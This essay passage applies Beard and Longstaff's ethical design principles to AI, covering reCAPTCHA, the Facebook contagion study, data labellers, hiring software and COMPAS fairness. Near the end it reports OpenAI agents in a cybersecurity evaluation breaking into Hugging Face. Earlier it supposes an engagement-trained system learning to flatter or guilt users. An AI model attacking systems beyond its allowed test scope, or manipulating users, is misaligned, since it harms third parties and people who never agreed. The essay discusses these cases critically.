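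Beard and Longstaff suggest that Google's later checkbox, "I'm not a robot", may have brought reCAPTCHA closer to the principle in so far as it stopped using people to train AI, but reCAPTCHA continued to do so. Visitors whom the software could not clear from their behaviour still got picture puzzles, and Google still described the answers as a way to annotate images and build datasets for machine learning. Many visitors had less to do after the change, but those who got puzzles had no better way to refuse than before.

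Their other remedy is to tell users and let them opt out. This would have been easy with the two-word version, because dropping the second word would not have weakened the test. But an opt-out falls short of the "explicit, enthusiastic consent" that Beard and Longstaff recommend two pages earlier, because a person who never notices it has not agreed to anything.

### Facebook and the ban on manipulation

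The 2014 study of emotional contagion was a more deliberate use of people. For a week in January 2012, Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock altered the news feeds of 689,003 Facebook users who did not know about the experiment. Some users saw fewer of their friends' positive posts and others saw fewer negative ones, while control groups lost posts at random. The researchers then counted emotional words in the users' own posts.

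People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, by about 0.1 percentage points, and slightly more negative ones. The standardised effect (the difference divided by the normal variation between people) was at most 0.02, and psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small. Word counts also measure mood only indirectly.

Beard and Longstaff judge the algorithm unethical as an artefact. They argue more generally that tools for predicting and altering behaviour risk treating human beings as objects. The tiny effect makes their worry about self-harm less pressing, though an average can hide a few people who reacted badly. It does not answer the complaint that users were treated merely as a means, because one person can wrong another without harming them. The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, but users who had accepted it years earlier did not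 know about the experiment and so could not refuse to take part. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out.

The researchers aimed to change users' emotions, and to do so they needed them not to know. This counts against one possible defence of the experiment, that it only replaced one selection of posts with another because Facebook's feed already selected posts by algorithm.

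The rule against manipulation condemns design that "intends to manipulate or exploit" people. That wording fits the Facebook study, but it does not cover manipulation that nobody intended. A company may train an AI system only to keep people talking for longer, and the system may learn to flatter them or make them feel guilty for leaving. The users then serve the company's goal in a way they have not agreed to. A reviewer should therefore look at what the system does to people as well as what its designers wanted.

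### The people who label the data

Many AI models depend on people who label examples, rate answers or screen out disturbing material. In *Politics by Automatic Means?* (2022), Cole, Cant and colleagues found that most guidelines for ethical AI dealt with privacy, transparency, governance and discrimination, and were hard to apply to the way people work.

Aubrey Blanche, whose AI edition draws attention to data labour, describes the work in her conference talk *Beyond Silicon Valley*, hosted by Conffab. She says that companies attract qualified people with offers of up to $150 an hour, and that the rate drops once they depend on the income. Tasks appear in a queue and vanish if nobody takes them. Workers who miss them lose priority for better-paid tasks, so some stay at their computers at all hours. They work under strict secrecy agreements, and those who see harmful material get no mental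 health support. Blanche says that workers in Kenya and Venezuela are especially exposed, but that laid-off American writers and diversity specialists now do this work too. She also says that every leading AI laboratory has relied on these practices, but the talk gives little evidence for this sweeping claim.

The educator Leon Furze also describes low pay in *Teaching AI Ethics 2026*. He cites research compiled by Privacy International, a campaign group, reporting that annotators in the United States might earn $10 to $25 an hour and those in Kenya as little as $1 to $2 for the same work. Lower living costs account for part of that gap. Furze adds that Scale AI, a data-labelling company, recruited Venezuelans during their country's economic crisis, and that the labelling platform Remotasks abruptly left Pakistan in 2024.

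Annotators are clearly part of the machine, and the issue is whether they are merely a part. They agreed to the work and are paid for it, unlike reCAPTCHA's users. If Kant is right that labour has a market price, a low wage alone does not show a violation. The way the work is organised is stronger evidence. A worker who agreed to one rate and now depends on a much lower one has not really consented to the second. A queue that penalises people for sleeping makes work hard to refuse. And a company that saves money by not offering counsellors to moderators is putting money ahead of their health, which a value hierarchy exists to prevent.

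Buyers of data can look for these faults. Blanche advises companies to ask the firms that supply their annotation about pay, breaks and working practices. A discussion paper announced in Weizenbaum Institute's *New Publication* (2025) offers guidance for researchers who commission such work. The Berlin institute developed the principles in workshops in 2024, with contributions from data workers and scholars.

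### The people whose words train the models

Far more people contribute to AI without any contract, through what they have published or typed into a chatbot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether using information derived from a person, such as their social media activity, counts as using the person. The case that it does is fairly weak for a published essay, since authors expect strangers to learn from their work, although few expected a machine to learn to compete with them. The case is stronger for a private conversation, where someone came for help and the company kept the exchange for its own purposes.

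Blanche does not accept terms of service as consent, because people have no time to read them, cannot follow the legal language, and, after agreeing once, swipe away the notice when the terms change. She also rejects the practice of collecting text from the web because nobody said not to. She cites the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay over books as a warning, but that settlement concerned pirated copies. The wider question of training on copyrighted work remains open in American courts, as The Rio Times reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

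Payment cannot replace consent. It compensates authors for a loss, but a writer who did not want to take part has still taken part. An opt-out is better than nothing, but it puts the effort on the person and usually comes too late, after a model has already learned from the text. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving set a more useful standard when it said that sharing data from cars is voluntary only if people have serious and practicable alternatives. A chatbot company could meet this standard by asking users before it trains on their conversations and giving the same service to those who decline. Developers cannot feasibly ask every author on the web, so they would have to justify some other measure, such as licensing large collections and respecting requests not to copy a site.

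### Limits on what people may choose

Besides using consent to protect people from designers, Beard and Longstaff include the rule "promote dignity", which says that technology should not let people treat themselves in ways inconsistent with their dignity, even if this partly limits their liberty. Their example is a platform on which people could sell themselves into slavery. In a footnote, they mention Bernd Brandes, who agreed to let Armin Meiwes kill and eat him.

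Few readers would defend either arrangement, but the examples are too extreme to show where the limit lies. Kant thought that people could treat themselves merely as means, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists lying and lust among his examples. A designer with similar views might block a dating app or an erotic story in the name of dignity. Beard and Longstaff also conflate a weaker claim with a stronger one. The weaker claim is that designers need not help with undignified choices, which leaves people free to go elsewhere. The stronger claim is that technology should not let people make such choices. This gives designers authority over people and conflicts with the next principle, that designers should maximise freedom.

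A narrower rule would stop people only from giving up the power to refuse. It would forbid the slavery platform, because a slave cannot later withdraw consent, but allow the dating app. It does not settle assisted dying, which is just as final but which many people regard as a dignified choice. For data work, the rule favours changing the terms over banning the job. If a company closed its moderation contracts because the work was undignified, the moderators would lose their income. The company could instead have paid for counsellors and let moderators turn down the worst material.

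## Applying the other six principles to an AI system

The company that sells software for ranking job applicants has a legitimate purpose, but it still has to satisfy principles 02 to 07. Suppose its program gives each application a score from 0 to 100 and shows the recruiter a list of applicants ordered by score.

### Self-determination: people who never chose the system

Beard and Longstaff ask designers to maximise the freedom of everyone their design affects, which need not mean offering as many choices as possible. The employer, not the applicants, chose the ranking software, and someone who needs the job can hardly refuse to be ranked by it. Beard and Longstaff call applicants like these non-users, and hold that they too should be able to choose which technologies shape their lives.

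Their case study is *Pokémon Go*, a phone game that drew crowds of players to real landmarks in 2016. Owners could ask to have a site removed but had to supply proof of ownership, photographs and map coordinates. Beard and Longstaff object that people who had nothing to do with the game had to earn the right to be left out of it.

The company could tell people about the ranking before they apply and let them ask for a human reader. This would be fairer than giving every applicant a veto, which would go too far because employers have always decided how to read applications. The company then needs to know whether asking puts applicants at a disadvantage. It could count how many ask and check whether they get interviews as often as similar applicants ranked by the software. If almost nobody asks, or those who do never get an interview, applicants don't have a real choice.

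Beard and Longstaff also say users should have the rights to whatever they produce with a technology, including data, and be able to transfer those rights through payment or a readable licence. Taken literally, this principle protects recruiters but not applicants, who write most of what the software processes. The company should extend the same rights to applicants and ask them before using their answers to train its next product.

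Nudges are design choices meant to influence people's decisions. Beard and Longstaff accept some of them because nobody can present a choice completely neutrally. They favour nudges that counter bias, encourage virtue or serve a person's own plan of life, provided the designer knows that plan. They also say a nudge should benefit the person it influences, not the designer or owner. The ranking software could counter bias by hiding names and photographs until the recruiter has read the work history. It could also tick "reject" in advance for everyone who scores below 50, but that would mainly save the recruiter from having to think about those candidates.

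The rule about benefit is too narrow, though. Hiding names helps applicants more than recruiters, and a nudge towards organ donation, which Beard and Longstaff give as an example of encouraging virtue, mainly helps the recipients. A better test might be whether recruiters would still accept the nudge once the company had explained it.

### Responsibility: who answers for a rejection

Under the responsibility principle, designers should anticipate all possible uses of a technology and design for them. Beard and Longstaff divide responsibility according to who controls what. Designers are responsible for a product's purpose, values and affordances, for any nudges, and for how open it is to other uses. Users are responsible for how they respond to those features and for any new uses they find. If an employer buys the ranking software to fill sales jobs and then uses it to decide which of its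 own staff to dismiss, the employer is mainly responsible, but the company that designed the software must explain why it left it open to that use. When a design harms non-users such as applicants, the designers carry most of the responsibility, and users who know about the harm share it.

Under these principles, nobody may blame the software. Beard and Longstaff deny that machines have moral agency, and they worry about large projects in which each team builds a small part and assumes somebody else is handling the ethics. If the ranking software marks down everyone who took a career break, perhaps nobody intended it, but somebody chose the past hiring decisions it was trained on, and somebody approved it for sale. Lancaster University Management School's *54 Degrees Issue 25* recommends clear human responsibility for the design, implementation and outcomes of hiring tools. A list of who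 made each decision would be good evidence of that. "The algorithm rejected you" is a bad sign, because it gives a cause but leaves out who is responsible.

Designers also have duties after release. They must deal with unexpected harm quickly, with an update or a recall. If they can no longer look after a product, they must hand it to someone who can, or else warn users and try to shut it down. An update to the ranking software helps only future applicants, so a company that finds a serious fault should also tell employers to reconsider the people the software wrongly marked down. To do this, the company must know which version scored each applicant.

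Beard and Longstaff would give every user a complete and indestructible history of the product, including the identities of everyone who designed, made, serviced or owned it. For an AI system, that history might name the people who labelled the data, and they would gain nothing from being named. Records of versions, data sources and test results are more useful. In her talk hosted by Conffab, Aubrey Blanche recommends data sheets, which describe where training data came from, and model cards, which document a model and its testing.

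### Net benefit: the good applicants it misses

Even good ranking software will push some strong applicants down the list. To decide when such harm is acceptable, Beard and Longstaff use the theory of double effect, which permits an unavoidable harm under five conditions:

- The designer intends only the good outcome.
- The good outweighs the harm.
- The harm is not the means of achieving the good.
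- The chosen means are not wrong in themselves.
- The designer has reduced the harm as far as possible without undermining the good.

Recruiters would save just as much time if every low score were deserved, so rejecting good people is a side effect of the software, not the means by which it saves time. A version that relied on applicants' private messages would fail, because it would invade their privacy as a means to its goal. Weighing the good against the harm is harder, because employers get most of the benefit while applicants bear most of the harm. Beard and Longstaff say elsewhere that whoever benefits from a technology should bear its risks, so the company can't simply weigh recruiters' saved hours against applicants' lost jobs.

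They also want designers to measure harm as carefully as success. This takes some effort in hiring, because the company never sees how rejected applicants would have done in the job. It could ask recruiters to read a random sample of low-ranked applications without seeing the scores. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,900 of 2,000 applications fall below the cut-off, and recruiters read 100 of those and would have interviewed 8. The software would then have missed roughly 150 people worth interviewing, which is 8 per cent of 1,900. The true number could be half or double that because the sample is small, but the company would otherwise have no estimate.

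When the measurements turn bad, a circuit breaker limits the damage, for instance by switching off the ranking and showing applications in random order. Blanche advises companies to write down the threshold in advance, because commercial pressure will overwhelm good intentions when the time comes. A company fails the test if it raises its threshold after crossing it.

### Fairness: audits, appeals and output tests

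To treat like cases alike, designers must base distinctions on differences that matter, and a correlation doesn't show that a difference matters. If staff from one suburb stayed longer in the past, the program may learn to favour that suburb's postcode. A postcode doesn't show whether an applicant can do the job, and it may be a stand-in for race, so removing race from the data doesn't make the software fair.

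Beard and Longstaff ask for an independent audit of data and algorithms, tests of the results, and a complaints process that people can trust to be impartial. In *Building AI, Responsibly*, Blanche advises teams to define fairness for the setting where they will use the system, and to keep testing how it treats people with different protected characteristics. An applicant who appeals should learn the main reasons for the score and be able to correct mistakes. The appeal should go to a person with the power to change the result, and if no appeal has ever changed one, the process probably exists only for appearance.

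### COMPAS and the conflict between measures of fairness

A company that tests its results must also choose a measure of fairness, and the measures can conflict. Beard and Longstaff's case study is COMPAS, Northpointe's program for estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Some American courts use its scores in sentencing. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) describes the dispute over COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

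Beard and Longstaff are not quite right to conclude that equal accuracy and equal "severity of error" are mathematically incompatible. If a program is wrong about 40 per cent of reoffenders and 40 per cent of non-reoffenders in every group, both its error rates and its accuracy, 60 per cent, are the same for every group. Chouldechova proved a conflict between equal error rates and equal predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who reoffend. This conflict arises when groups reoffend at different rates, unless the program never flags anyone wrongly. In ProPublica's Florida data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended.

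In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people have reoffending rates of 50 and 30 per cent. In both groups the program flags 60 per cent of reoffenders, and 60 per cent of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders whom the program flags | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone whom the program flags | 500 | 300 |
| Non-reoffenders whom the program flags | 200 | 120 |
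| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 ≈ 17% |

Chouldechova's formula shows why the last row differs:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the reoffending rate, PPV is the predictive value and FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the program misses. PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but p differs, so the false positive rates must differ too. The designers could equalise those rates by flagging 280 non-reoffenders in group B instead of 120. But then only 39 per cent of the people flagged in group B would reoffend, so a flag would indicate a different likelihood of reoffending in each group. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) contains a parallel proof for graded scores.

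Which measure matters more depends on what a flag leads to, since a false flag does much more damage if it leads to prison than if it leads to extra support. Designers also shouldn't conclude too early that mathematics makes unequal errors unavoidable. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) cites research finding that a prediction problem almost always has several equally accurate models, so a company can look for one whose errors fall more evenly. Better statistics can't fix a bad measure of the outcome. The COMPAS data record arrests, so heavier policing of one group raises its apparent reoffending rate. Ranking software has the same weakness if it learns what a good employee is from biased managers' opinions.

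Beard and Longstaff also cite a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid as suggesting that human assessors were slightly better than COMPAS. Dressel and Farid paid online workers to judge short descriptions of 1,000 defendants. The workers' pooled answers were right 67 per cent of the time and COMPAS was right 65.2 per cent of the time, results that Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) describes as statistically the same. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, point out that individual workers did slightly but significantly worse than COMPAS. The workers also had help that judges rarely get. They saw only a few relevant facts and learned after each answer whether it was correct.

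In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, but algorithms beat people in three other datasets. In one of these, participants read fuller descriptions and got no feedback. The half of offenders they judged riskiest included 58 per cent of those who later returned to prison, barely better than chance. The half that an established risk tool ranked riskiest included 74 per cent.

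Better predictions do not guarantee better decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial in which a risk tool's advice did not make judges' cash bail decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the tool, or with a language model of the time, would have made the decisions less accurate. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of the research, finds at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far. The ranking company should therefore compare recruiters who see its scores with recruiters who don't.

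### Accessibility: no edge cases

Beard and Longstaff tell designers to plan for whoever is likely to use a product, including the most vulnerable. They reject the term "edge cases", which designers sometimes use for people outside their target audience. Suppose the ranking company adds a recorded video interview. An applicant with a stammer may run out of time, and a blind applicant may not find the record button. The company should ask whom it forgot when it imagined a typical applicant, and seek out disabled and older testers, because volunteers may not be varied enough. It should also check who gives up halfway, because a fairness test that uses only scores would miss people who never received one.

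Blanche prefers the term "stress case" and argues that designing for the people at most risk gives everyone a better product, so there is no trade-off with efficiency. Clearer instructions often do help everyone without making the process less efficient. But offering a human interviewer to people who can't use the video costs money, and the company should accept that cost.

Some gaps are harder to close because of physical limits. The French company Carmat made an artificial heart that fitted 86 per cent of men but only 20 per cent of women. Beard and Longstaff ask for continued work on a smaller heart and credit the company with being candid about the device's limits, but they do not conclude that Carmat should have withheld it. Software companies rarely face such a physical obstacle.

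Under the rule "succeed slow", designers test thoroughly before release instead of launching a bare product and fixing faults later. By the time customers discover a fault in ranking software, people may already have missed out on jobs because of it. In the public account that Beard and Longstaff require, designers must also state the technology's expected good and justify its remaining harms. In *The new rules of ethical design in tech*, Beard (2019) adds that a team should explain why a product is worth releasing if some people can't use it. Applicants should be able to find that explanation before they apply.

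### Purpose: honesty about what a score means

Beard and Longstaff compare a design to a promise to solve somebody's problem, so the designer must be honest about its limits and make it fit for the task. If the ranking company claims to find people who will do a job well, it needs evidence that its scores predict later performance in that kind of job. It is often easier to test whether the scores match past recruiters' choices, but a good match may only mean that the program has copied the recruiters' mistakes. If that is its only evidence, the company should say that its software predicts whom recruiters would have picked.

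A warning in small print doesn't make a product fit for its purpose. Beard and Longstaff use the case of swimwear that online shoppers found in 2018 with labels telling them not to wear it in water. The ranking company might similarly state in its contract that employers should not reject anyone on a score alone, while giving them a button that rejects everyone below a chosen score. Beard suggests asking what users would infer from a product if they had no instructions. Recruiters would infer from the button that the software is meant for rejecting people by score.

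### General-purpose AI and the unforeseeable

Beard and Longstaff also advise designers not to make a single design serve too many purposes. Developers can't follow this advice when they build a general-purpose language model, which one customer uses to rank applicants and another to tutor children, and they can't list every use either. In an article on AI from 2023 or later, The Ethics Centre accepted that people had yet to discover many of AI's uses, but still asked developers to anticipate and design for all of them.

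In May 2026 The Ethics Centre acknowledged that systems whose designers cannot fully explain them "don't fit neatly" into frameworks made for technologies that are easier to understand. One of its examples was bias in a hiring recommendation. The 2018 principles work fairly well in that case, because an auditor can test a screening program's results without knowing how it reaches them. The wide range of uses for AI systems makes the principles harder to apply than the lack of a full explanation does.

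A workable version of the rule would divide the task between the model's developer and the ranking company. The developer would plan for the kinds of harm the model makes easier, such as fraud, and publish what it has tested. The ranking company, which both uses the model and designs its own product, would test the model for hiring and take responsibility for that use. Because a change to the model could suddenly alter applicants' scores, the developer would have to announce updates and the company would have to test again.

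Beard and Longstaff do not blame designers for unforeseeable effects. They also let designers go ahead despite a foreseen abuse that cannot be prevented, such as murder with a hammer, if the designers do not intend the harm, the benefits outweigh it and they have taken all reasonable steps against it. The first excuse is too generous to general-purpose AI if it covers every event that nobody predicted, because developers of the least predictable systems would then escape the most blame. It should apply only if the developer could not have foreseen that kind of harm. A developer who knows that an AI agent may behave unexpectedly can still limit its access, monitor it and prepare to stop it.

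In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A company that tests how well its agents can hack has reason to expect that they might do so outside the test, even if it had no way to predict the particular target. The Ethics Centre's earlier article had also named fully autonomous agents among the technologies that people might decide not to develop. The excuse that the attack was unforeseeable therefore looks weak. OpenAI's better defence would be that it took all reasonable steps, which depends on evidence about its safeguards.

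Beard and Longstaff's account doesn't allow blaming the agents either, because they claim a machine could not have acted otherwise. That claim is less convincing for an agent that chooses between plans than for a wheelbarrow. There is still a practical reason to hold people responsible, because OpenAI's staff decided to run the evaluation and what precautions to take, while Hugging Face had no say in either decision.
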